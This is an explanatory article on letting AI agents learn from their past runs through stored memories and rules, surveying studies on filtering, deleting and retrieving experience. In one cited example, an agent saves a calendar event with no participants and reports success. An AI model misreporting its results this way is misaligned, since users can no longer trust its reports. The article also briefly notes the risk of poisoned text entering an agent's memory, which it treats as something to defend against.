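# Conditions for letting AI agents learn from their own past runs

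## How an agent can learn from its past runs without retraining

Learning from past runs is a way to improve an AI agent by changing what it reads instead of retraining its model. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results. A run is one attempt at a task. A run does not change the model's weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, so the model retains nothing from it when the next run starts.

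Developers get round this by saving text outside the model, known as the agent's memory, and giving some of it back when a new task arrives. When ChatGPT seems to remember that a user is vegetarian, a separate system has saved that fact and passes it to each new conversation, and the model itself has learned nothing (Bronsdon, *The State of Agent Memory*, 2026). Memory can also hold an agent's own successes and mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, counts this among memory's main attractions because it lets an agent adapt to its work without changing the weights.

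### The learning loop

Here x is a task, τ (tau) is the agent's run on that task, and y is the outcome. The memory consists of M, a store of past runs, and S, a store of rules drawn from those runs. The system handles each new task in five steps.

1. A task x arrives.
2. The system searches both stores for material that bears on x and assembles a text m = Retrieve(M, S, x). This text has to fit within a size limit B.
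3. The model reads x and m, and acts. The run is the sequence τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each a is an action and each o is what the agent observed after it.
4. An outcome signal gives y. It may be a test, a person's verdict or a second model acting as judge.
5. The system adds the record (x, τ, y) to M, and it may write, revise or delete rules in S.

The weights do not appear in step 5. Apart from chance in the model's output, anything the agent does differently next time comes from M, S or the task. The notation simplifies that of Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *From Storage to Experience*. They use one store for everything and have the agent search it again at every step of a run. They also require a set of rules to be far shorter than the runs it came from.

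*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the two stores episodic and semantic memory, and gives an example of how material passes from the first to the second. An agent fails a coding problem three times. It reads the three records, notices that it keeps forgetting the case where the input list is empty, and stores that observation. On the next attempt, it retrieves the observation and checks for an empty list.

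In an invented example, a hospital has an agent that answers staff questions by writing queries to the records database. A manager asks how many patients the hospital admitted with pneumonia in March 2026. The agent's query leaves out the date, so it counts every pneumonia admission since the records began in 2016, and the agent reports 6,140 instead of 58. A week later, somebody asks about hip replacements in the first quarter, and the agent leaves out the date again because it has no information from the first run.

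If this agent has a memory, the system stores the question, the query and the verdict in M when a records analyst marks the pneumonia answer wrong. The agent may also use that record to write a rule for S: "If the question names a period, filter by date before counting." When the hip-replacement question arrives, step 2 can retrieve the failed run, the rule, or both.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a test quite close to this. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the difficulty that, in step 5, the model has to decide what is worth keeping before it knows what will come next. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiments, describes a test in which Claude queries a database to answer a series of questions. After each answer, Claude learns the correct one and may write a memory. Each question starts a new session, and only the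 memory directory carries over.

Models differed in how much of the loop they completed. Sonnet 4.6 stopped after guessing why an answer was wrong, and left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop, and most of its entries recorded a rule along with the evidence that it was right. Sonnet 4.6 also read its memory before answering less than half the time. Instructing it to read the files first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score. A memory directory therefore doesn't guarantee learning, at least in weaker models, which may write poor notes or never open them.

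Even a good rule helps only if step 2 finds it, and the size limit B makes that harder. The limit exists because a model can read only so much at once and uses long inputs less well. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) discusses this decline as "context rot", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) treats the model's attention as a budget that each piece of text uses up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session, according to 机器之心. But a tight limit can leave out the rule the agent needs. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test. Its software picked only six memory entries, and did so before it received the task. It included the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when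 one was available.

### Where the idea comes from

Reusing stored experience predates language models and began in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The basic algorithms of the time used each experience once to adjust a neural network, then discarded it. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others are hard to obtain. Lin's remedy was experience replay, in which the program stores each experience (the situation, the action, the next situation and the reward) and presents it to the learning algorithm repeatedly, as if it were happening again.

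Lin warned that if the laws of the environment change quickly, old experiences become irrelevant or even harmful. Replaying one case too often also causes problems. Suppose an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time. If a program has just escaped the penalty and trains on that case many times, it will come to treat the action as harmless.

Two decades later the technique helped a neural network learn to play video games from the pixels on the screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stored the most recent million frames of play and updated the weights on small random samples of them, so each frame could be used in many updates. Random sampling also avoided training on runs of similar consecutive frames, and it dampened a feedback loop in which the program's current behaviour determines what it sees next and therefore what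 it learns. Their deep Q-network beat earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. It sampled all stored frames equally, which the team recognised as a weakness. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replayed some experiences more often than others and did better than equal sampling on 41 of 49 games.

In all of this work, a training algorithm used the stored experience to update the weights. Language models made another approach possible because they can read lessons from earlier runs. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the early landmark. In its method, one model acts, an evaluator scores the run, and a model then writes a critique of what went wrong, which the agent reads on its next attempt. In one example, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. The model wrote in its critique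 that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt the agent went there and succeeded.

The agent's memory usually held only one to three critiques, but it completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. It kept improving over 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without critiques stopped improving after six or seven. On a shopping website the agent did not improve, and the team ended the test after four rounds. The method also did not help a weaker model solve programming problems.

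Another experiment tested critiques with and without an outcome signal on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The plain model solved 60%. It solved 68% with critiques and tests, but only 52% with critiques alone, plausibly because it had no tests to show whether the code worked and kept editing programs that were already right. These figures are suggestive at best, since eight points on 50 problems is only four problems.

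Reflexion is now dated, and its setting was easier than the hospital's in one respect, because the agent retried the same task with the same mug and lamp. In the hospital, a note from the pneumonia question has to help with a question about hip replacements, and success on retries is weak evidence that it will. Storing only critiques of failures may also be wrong for newer models. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's database test, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when instructed to record only failures.

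### Three things that people call learning

Retraining changes the model's weights. The hospital could train the model on a few thousand corrected queries, and the model might then filter by date without a reminder. But if filtering by date turned out to be wrong, the hospital would have no written instruction to identify as the cause.

A model can also learn within a single run from what it reads. If the agent sees 6,140 pneumonia admissions, finds the number absurd and adds the date filter, that correction is lost when the run ends. Long runs often involve compaction, in which the model summarises earlier steps so that it can continue the same task in a fresh context. Anthropic's definition of agent memory, as 机器之心 reports it, excludes weight changes, learning within one conversation and compaction.

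The remaining method, and the subject here, is memory across runs. According to AI Engineer's guide to agent memory, it changes the information the model receives but not the model's parameters. To tell whether an agent with such a memory is learning, Lorica suggests comparing it with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks. An agent that solves 95% of its tasks may not be learning, because the copy might do just as well.

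Memory across runs has the advantage over retraining that people can read, edit and undo it. The hospital's analyst can open S and change or delete the rule about dates, and the next run will follow the new text. Shinn and colleagues made a similar case for written critiques, which they thought people could monitor before an agent acted on them.

Deleting a bad rule does not fully undo its effects. The rule no longer reaches future runs directly, but the runs it already shaped are still in M, and the agent may have drawn further rules from them. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that researchers had put more effort into accumulating and retrieving stored material than into governing or recovering it.

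Memory takes up space in the model's context on every run that loads it, and a wrong note causes harm each time. Wrong notes can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. Bronsdon, in a newsletter sponsored by a seller of memory software, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

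There is also some doubt about how often the loop improves anything. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve by revising the software and instructions around a fixed model. It found that the gains were unreliable and costly, and did not carry over consistently to other settings. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) attributes the problem to selection. Across seven methods and six models, the candidate changes to prompts, skills and memories included helpful ones, but the scores used to choose between them were so noisy that selection did no better than chance at telling helpful changes from harmful ones. Results are worse with no feedback at all. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote experts' written procedures without any task, run or verdict to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents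 using the rewritten versions scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench, a test of such procedures. The procedures had drifted towards what the models would have written anyway, and the expert knowledge that the models lacked was lost first.

### Replaying experience and replaying a run

The word "replay" has a second meaning, easily confused with Lin's. Experience replay gives a stored run back to the agent as material to learn from. Run replay reproduces a recorded run, or executes it again, so that somebody can inspect or test it, whether or not the agent learns anything. At the hospital, experience replay means showing the agent its failed pneumonia query before it works on hip replacements. Run replay means returning to the pneumonia question, with the database as it stood that day, to find where the date was lost or check whether the new rule would have made the answer correct.

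Learning from a run and executing it again also require different records. An agent may be able to learn from a short summary with a verdict, but executing a run again requires its exact inputs and the outputs of its tools. AI Engineer points out that a saved checkpoint lets interrupted work resume but does not by itself make the experience available to a new task.

### Why the loop needs conditions

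In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) names feedback quality, the interaction of successive updates and independent validation as central constraints on self-improving systems. People propose more specific conditions for agents with memory, each meant to prevent one way that learning from past runs can fail. They ask for a trustworthy judgement of each run because an agent that mistakes 6,140 for a correct answer will store the faulty query as a model to follow. Memory also has to stay accurate as hospitals change their databases. Traceable lessons and replayable runs would let an analyst who finds a bad rule see which run produced it and what happened in that run. Regression tests check for questions the agent used to answer correctly and now gets wrong. People also want each lesson to have a narrow scope, because a rule such as "always filter to the current year" suits admission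 counts but could hide a patient's penicillin reaction from 2017. Finally, they ask for defences against poisoned input because, as Ding and colleagues warn, malicious text that enters memory in one ordinary session can take effect long after the attacker has gone.

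## Reusing whole past runs as examples

The simplest way to use the store M is to show the agent old runs on similar tasks. The agent reads them as worked examples before it starts, without anyone having to turn them into rules first. Systems often choose the runs by similarity, in four steps.

1. An encoder, which is a separate model, converts the new task into a vector: a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
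2. The system compares this vector u with the vector v of each stored task. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.
3. The system ranks the stored tasks by this score and takes the top K.
4. It puts those K tasks and their runs into the prompt, along with the new task.

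At the hospital, the question about hip replacements would score high against the one about pneumonia, because both ask for a count over a period. But the score depends only on the questions, so if M holds two runs of the pneumonia question, one that filtered by date and one that did not, both get the same score and the agent may be given either. The quality of the examples therefore depends on which runs the system lets into M.

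### Which runs to keep

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four policies for adding records to memory, using three agents that ran mostly on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent, which resembles the invented hospital agent, writes code to answer clinicians' questions from patient records. It was tested on 2,392 questions, with four past runs as examples for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path over three seconds, with one past run as an example. A path counted as a success if its average distance from the correct path was below 2.5. The CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks one of 34 labels for the type of attack, with three past runs as examples. AgentDriver and the CIC-IoT Agent find past runs by comparing numerical features of the situation instead of text.

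Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The four policies were to add nothing, add every run, add only the runs that a language model approved, and add only the runs that matched the known correct answer. The last policy stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
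| Store every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Model as filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Ground-truth filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored every run than when they learned nothing. The ground-truth filter worked best for all three agents. The model filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's score, but AgentDriver scored lower with it than with a fixed memory. For the CIC-IoT Agent, the first three policies scored within a point of each other, a difference that could easily be chance on 1,200 cases.

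The number of stored runs does not explain these differences. AgentDriver ended with 1,161 records under the model filter and 1,178 under the ground-truth filter, but its scores differed by 14 points. A likelier cause is the judging model's instructions, which were to check whether the path headed generally towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions. A path can do all that and still be far from the correct one.

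EHRAgent's model filter was even cruder, since it kept every run in which the agent signaled that it considered the task complete. The agent added 1,781 runs under this filter but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than 1,000 of the added runs must have been wrong. It still scored more than twice as high as when it stored every run. A poor filter can therefore be much better than none, but AgentDriver's result means that developers can't count on that.

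### Why stored mistakes come back

Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this experience-following. For EHRAgent, they measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarised code. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because similar questions call for similar code whether or not the agent copies. A more convincing experiment let AgentDriver retrieve the same records as before but replaced the agent's own paths in them with the correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct paths from the start under every policy. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or used the model filter. The gap closed with the ground-truth filter, and after about 2,000 runs the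 agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones.

Experience-following helps when the example is good, but it leads to two problems. The first is error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a faulty run, repeats the fault, and stores the result, which can then mislead later runs. If the hospital agent stores its undated pneumonia query, it may leave the date out of the hip-replacement query too, and M would then hold two bad examples for the next question about a time period.

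The other problem is misaligned experience replay, in which a record matches the new task but is a poor guide to it. The original study identified such records by looking for cases where the tasks looked alike but the outputs did not. The 2026 version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* emphasizes runs that seem correct but are misleading or of little value as examples.

Suppose the hospital opened a new ward in January 2026, and somebody asks how many patients it admitted in March. The agent filters by month but not by year. The answer is still right, because the ward has been open for only one March, and the analyst approves it. If the agent reuses that query for a question about pneumonia, the count will include every March since 2016. A filter that checks only the answer would not catch this mistake. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents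 that act in physical or simulated surroundings, likewise concludes from earlier research that a stored run can be relevant and successful and still not help with the current task.

### How far errors can spread

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a filter matters. Suppose the agent errs 20% of the time after reading a correct example and 80% of the time after reading a wrong one. Let w be the share of wrong records in M. The chance e that the next run is wrong is then

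e = 0.2(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.2 + 0.6w.

If the system stores every run, w stops changing when new runs are wrong exactly as often as the stored ones, so that w = e:

w = 0.2 + 0.6w
0.4w = 0.2
w = 0.5.

Half the records in memory end up wrong, and the agent fails half its tasks, compared with a fifth if its examples were correct. Starting with only correct records delays this but doesn't prevent it. If a memory starts with 100 correct records and grows to 2,400, about 36% of them will be wrong on average, and that share will still be rising.

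Now add a filter that removes 90% of wrong runs and keeps all the correct ones. For each run the agent makes, an average of 0.1e wrong records and 1 − e correct ones enter M. The share settles where

w = 0.1e / (0.1e + 1 − e) = (0.02 + 0.06w) / (0.82 − 0.54w)
0.54w² − 0.76w + 0.02 = 0
w ≈ 0.027.

(The other solution is above 1, so it can't be a share.) Under 3% of the memory is now wrong, and the agent fails 21.6% of its tasks. A filter that catches only half the wrong runs still holds the share of wrong records to about 18% and the failure rate to 31%. No filter can bring failures below 20% here, because the agent fails that often even with a correct example.

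In this model, the agent reads one example per task, drawn at random from M, and the 20% and 80% never change. Every run is either right or wrong, the filter never rejects a correct run, and nothing leaves the memory. Real systems retrieve the most similar records, often several at once, so errors can cluster. For example, an agent might get most questions about dates wrong while its average accuracy looks fine.

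The result depends most on how closely the agent follows a bad example. If a wrong example raised the error rate only from 20% to 30%, an agent that stored every run would settle at about 22% wrong (solving w = 0.2 + 0.1w, where w is the share of runs that are wrong), and a filter would help little.

### Deleting records that do not help

A filter at the entrance cannot tell how a record will perform as an example. Xiong and colleagues therefore also tested ways of deleting records later. Periodic deletion removes what the agent rarely retrieves. For EHRAgent, that meant any record it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. History-based deletion looks at the runs that used a record: once the agent has retrieved it about five times, the system deletes it if those runs scored below a threshold on average. A combined policy applies both tests. (The study's formula would delete only records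 that fail both, but this policy left the smallest memories, so failing either one must have been enough.)

When runs were judged against ground truth, periodic deletion cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. History-based deletion raised accuracy from about 39% to 42.65%, and combining the two policies raised it to 42.88% with 248 records. The CIC-IoT Agent gained four points from history-based deletion. The records this policy removed had resembled the new tasks about as closely as those it kept, but the agent's outputs had matched the removed records less closely, which fits the account of misaligned replay.

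With the model as judge, history-based deletion lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's score from 60.67% to 53.08% and AgentDriver's from 37.04% to 34.02%. The judge's unreliable verdicts had already let bad runs into memory, and now they also caused good runs to be deleted. The 2026 version of the study describes the results of later tasks as free quality labels for stored records. The labels do take no extra work if somebody is already checking those tasks properly, but otherwise they are only as reliable as the judge.

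Results were broadly encouraging under two harder conditions, again with ground truth available. In one, tasks were sorted into three groups and presented one group after another, so the kind of task changed abruptly. EHRAgent and AgentDriver generally lost little performance compared with a mixed order. EHRAgent did better with the combined policy than with history-based deletion alone, plausibly because periodic deletion removed records that had scored well in the previous group but were no longer relevant.

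In the other test, the team capped EHRAgent's memory at its initial 100 records. Whenever the memory exceeded the limit, the system deleted the record with the lowest average score. The agent still did better than with its fixed initial memory, so replacing weak examples helped even when the memory didn't grow.

### Choosing examples by their measured usefulness

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) extended the idea of scoring examples. They gave GPT-4o-mini between 4 and 18 human-written examples, had it attempt training tasks, and stored only the successful runs. The agent searches its memory again at every step, using its goal, plan and latest reasoning, so it can draw on different runs at different points in a task.

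Storing successful runs was enough to raise the agent's performance on new tasks. Its score rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks that Shinn and colleagues had used for Reflexion. It also rose from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements to make new ones. The larger GPT-4o scored 88% on ALFWorld with only the human-written examples, so adding stored runs improved performance about as much as switching to the larger model. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate in a poster that using the smaller model instead would save more than $500,000 over a million tasks, though both models are now old.

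Most of the improvement came in the first quarter of the training tasks. As the database grows, the agent retrieves each new run less often, so each addition matters less. The results also varied when the team repeated the whole process. Early successes shape later runs, so small differences at the start can compound and produce databases of quite different quality.

The team made use of this variation. They grew five databases in parallel, and after 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, they replaced the worst performer with a copy of the best. This selects whole collections, including whatever value lies in the way the examples complement each other. They also scored each single run τ by

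Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ),

where the sums cover every task i for which the agent retrieved τ. Here oᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded at that task and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ while working on it. A run that the agent retrieved four times in a task that succeeded and twice in one that failed scores 4/6, or about 0.67. For each training task, the system keeps the successful run with the highest Q from any of the five databases.

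Using both methods, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on database queries. On Wordcraft, choosing single runs without the other method worked best, at 72%. These methods need plenty of data. After 100 training tasks on ALFWorld, the combination scored 81%, slightly below the 84% from simply storing successful runs. It took 3,500 tasks to reach 93%. Training with five parallel databases also takes five times as many model calls.

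To test whether Q identifies good examples, the team built one database from the successful runs with the highest Q scores and another from those with the lowest. The high-scoring database gave better results on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every size, but on database-query tasks only when the example databases were small. Every run in both had succeeded, so a success label leaves out part of what makes a good example. Q is also biased, because a run retrieved mostly for easy tasks will score well whether or not it helps. Comparing only runs on the same training task should reduce that bias.

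The same runs can also be used for retraining. When Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them, its scores improved more than they had from using the runs as examples in the prompt on ALFWorld (23 points versus 20) and Wordcraft (19 versus 14), but less on database queries (4 versus 7).

### Do newer models still follow their examples?

Whole past runs remain useful to newer models. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Agents that retrieved past runs beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and task type. The household score rose from 29.3% to 41.6% for Llama and from 72.7% to 96.0% for Gemma. Past runs also did better than stored rules in seven of the nine combinations, and the team found signs that such rules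 can reintroduce errors.

Wang and colleagues' memory kept failures as well as successes, which seems to conflict with the poor results Xiong and colleagues got in 2025 from storing every run. But Wang and colleagues compared using past runs with using no memory, while Xiong and colleagues compared storing every run with keeping a small set of mostly correct examples, which is harder to beat. Wang and colleagues also recorded the outcome with each run, which may have made the failures less misleading.

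In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, depend on the examples they are given. They emptied the stored runs, shuffled their steps or swapped in runs from unrelated tasks. In a system where several agents share a memory, shuffling the steps of runs that the agents had collected themselves lowered GPT-5.2's score on ALFWorld from 75.4% to 47.0%. Corrupting summaries of past runs made much less difference.

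How much the examples mattered varied with the task. Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 multi-step factual questions correctly with proper examples and 63 with irrelevant ones, presumably because it already knew enough to answer. In terms of the error model, a bad example hardly changes the error rate on such questions, so stored mistakes should spread much less.

A run that makes sense but is wrong for the present task is more dangerous than a shuffled run, which may simply confuse a model. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) created this case in *Experience Rot* by changing a tool without notice after an agent had used it correctly. In one example, they renamed a calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The agent could see the new name in the tool's description but wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the agent reported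 success.

Xu and colleagues tested six recent models, several of them small, fast versions. In the hardest condition, a number such as a task's priority changed meaning, and the documentation did not explain it. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with valid experience 100%, and agents with outdated experience 23%. In a related test with full documentation, the success rate after a change was 46% for agents with one earlier task and 26% for agents with ten. Most of these agents had the earlier task in the same conversation. Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 points when it came from a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved skill, compared with 53 points when it was in the conversation.

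Some models did much better because they checked their work. After every change, Qwen3.8-Flash read back what the service had stored, and it nearly always recovered. Across the models, agents that copied the old usage and then read back the result corrected the error in 94 of 97 cases. An agent can therefore follow an example closely without passing on the mistake, provided the tool lets it see what it did.

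Stronger models do not seem much better at rejecting bad advice. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) tested five models with short notes instead of whole runs, some of them plausible but wrong. The models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of web tasks. On the tasks where it complied, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. The weakest model, a small version of Gemma 4, fell only from 23.4% to 21.3% on the tasks where it complied, because it was already failing most of them. The test used 77 tasks, chosen because memory had changed their outcome before, so the losses in everyday use are probably smaller.

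## Turning past runs into rules

A rule covers a whole class of tasks, not just the one occasion recorded in a stored run. According to Luo and colleagues, drawing rules from runs compresses a growing store and gives the agent guidance for tasks unlike any it has seen. Rules are also quicker to check. The hospital's analyst could review fifty rules in an afternoon, but not thousands of runs.

A rule is shorter than a run because it omits details, and these may include the conditions under which the pattern held. Suppose the hospital agent's memory holds three runs:

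1. The agent answers the question about pneumonia admissions without filtering by date and gets it wrong.
2. The agent tries the same question again, filters by date and answers 58, which is right.
3. Somebody asks whether a patient has ever reacted to penicillin. The agent searches the whole record with no date filter and finds a reaction from 2017, which is right.

A model that compares only the first two runs might write the rule "Always filter by date," while one that reads all three can write "If the question names a period, filter by date. Otherwise, search the whole record." Both rules fix the pneumonia query, but an agent following the first could miss the 2017 reaction by searching only the current year.

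*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the common tendency towards short, generic text "brevity bias". It cites earlier work on improving the instructions given to a model that writes software tests. The methods kept producing nearly the same sentence: "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected." This is good advice for any program, so it contains nothing specific to the one being tested.

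### ExpeL's list of rules

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that later systems modified. Its agent attempted each training task up to a fixed number of times, with written critiques between attempts, as in Reflexion. GPT-4 then compared a failed run with a successful run of the same task, and looked for good practices shared by successful runs of different tasks.

After each reading, GPT-4 could change the list of rules. ADD created a rule with a score of 2, UPVOTE and EDIT raised the score by 1, and DOWNVOTE lowered it by 1. The system removed a rule when its score reached 0, so two downvotes would remove a newly added rule such as "Always filter by date". This gave some protection against a rule drawn from a lucky run. But GPT-4 voted on whether a rule agreed with the runs it had just read, without checking whether agents did better when they followed the rule.

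Every prompt included the whole list of rules and similar successful runs. GPT-3.5, which did the tasks, improved from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a test of multi-step factual questions, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld's household tasks. Rules alone worked better than runs alone on HotpotQA (36% against 31%), but runs alone worked better on ALFWorld (55% against 50%). Zhao and colleagues attribute the ALFWorld result to the specific sequences of actions that household tasks require.

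The HotpotQA score fell to 32% when GPT-3.5 wrote the rules instead of GPT-4, and rules written by people did no better. These models are long out of date, but the instructions Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4 still matter. They told it to make every rule generally applicable and not to mention the runs behind it. That invites rules like "Always filter by date", and readers can't see where a rule came from.

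### Learning from a single attempt

ExpeL's comparisons need tasks that the agent can retry, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore drew lessons from single runs. The agent's own model judges whether a run succeeded, then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. On shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time when it used lessons only from successes and 49.7% when it also used lessons from failures.

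Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, also used single attempts, but gave each rule an explicit trigger and action. In one of their runs, the agent tried to email people by name, and the email tool rejected the names because it needed addresses. The resulting rule's trigger is having only the recipients' names, and its action is to look up and check their addresses before sending. A written trigger keeps the condition attached to the advice, but a model that has seen one run still has to guess how broadly the lesson applies.

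In this study, lessons from failures alone gave the best overall score, 58.9%, compared with 49.9% for lessons from successes alone and 56.1% for lessons from both. The advantage came entirely from search tasks, where it helps to know which approaches to avoid. For tasks that required a series of actions, lessons from successes worked slightly better. In Anthropic's database test, however, recording only failures hurt the stronger models. The best mix seems to depend on the task and the model.

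### Finding the decision behind a failure

The step at which a run fails is often not the step at which it went wrong. A purchase might fail at step 15 because the agent assumed at step 3 that the account had a payment method. At IBM, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, have a model trace each outcome back through the agent's reasoning before it writes anything. The model separates what directly triggered a failure from the decision that started the chain. It then writes tips of three kinds:

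- A strategy tip comes from a clean success. Before checkout, the agent should confirm the cart, the address and the payment method.
- A recovery tip comes from an error that the agent overcame. If checkout fails for lack of a payment method, it should add one before retrying.
- An optimisation tip comes from a success that took needless steps. To empty a cart, the agent should use the single command for it instead of removing items one by one.

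Each tip has a trigger, concrete steps and the identifier of the run it came from. The system can also split a run into subtasks, such as logging in and fetching data, and write tips for each. A tip about logging in to a music service can then help an agent log in to a payment app.

The model's account of why a run failed is a hypothesis, and nobody tests it by rerunning the task with a different step 3. Fang and colleagues also did not compare tips written with and without the tracing. They varied how finely the system split runs and how it retrieved tips, so how much the tracing itself contributes is unknown.

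### Revising rules without losing them

As rules accumulate, they overlap and conflict. ReasoningBank adds new rules without changing the old ones. IBM's system groups tips about similar subtasks and has a model merge the duplicates. If tips conflict, those from successful runs take precedence.

Asking a model to rewrite the entire collection is riskier. Zhang and colleagues tracked an agent that did this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Its accuracy was 66.7% when its memory held 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models read). At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored without any memory.

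Their own method, ACE, stores rules as separate entries in a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and separate counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. A model attempts the task as Generator and marks the entries it used, then draws lessons from the run as Reflector and turns them into a few new or changed entries as Curator. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, so one bad update can't wipe out everything else. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6% over competing methods on agent tasks. ACE also improved without correct answers to learn from, using signals such as whether the agent's code ran.

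### Getting the right rule to the agent

ACE keeps its playbook long on purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions and can pick out what they need. Results from Allard and colleagues suggest a limit. When they gave their agent randomly chosen rules, its success rate peaked at 40 to 60 rules and then declined. The best random set scored 53.8%, compared with 56.1% for twenty rules chosen by a model and 53.3% for twenty chosen because they came from similar tasks. Similarity search found earlier tasks that used the same tools, such as the calendar, but not necessarily lessons about the mistake the agent was likely to make.

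By default, ReasoningBank retrieves only the items from the single most similar past task. It also asks the agent to state at each step whether it will use each item, so the agent can reject a poor match. IBM's team tried both similarity search and selection by a model. In one of their settings, the agent used tips from only the three most similar past tasks and completed 66.7% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 69.6% without memory.

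The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without rules in each study's main configuration. In the last AppWorld row, a task counts as completed only if the agent completed every version of it.

| Study | Acting model | Test | No rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Websites | 46.7 | 53.9 |
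| Ouyang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software repair | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | AppWorld | 69.6 | 73.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | AppWorld, all versions | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Allard and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Simulated phone | 48.3 | 56.1 |

Much of the improvement is in consistency. In AppWorld, the agent improved far more at completing every version of a task than at completing single tasks. On the simulated phone, rules helped the agent more with succeeding in all three attempts at a task than with solving tasks it had never solved before.

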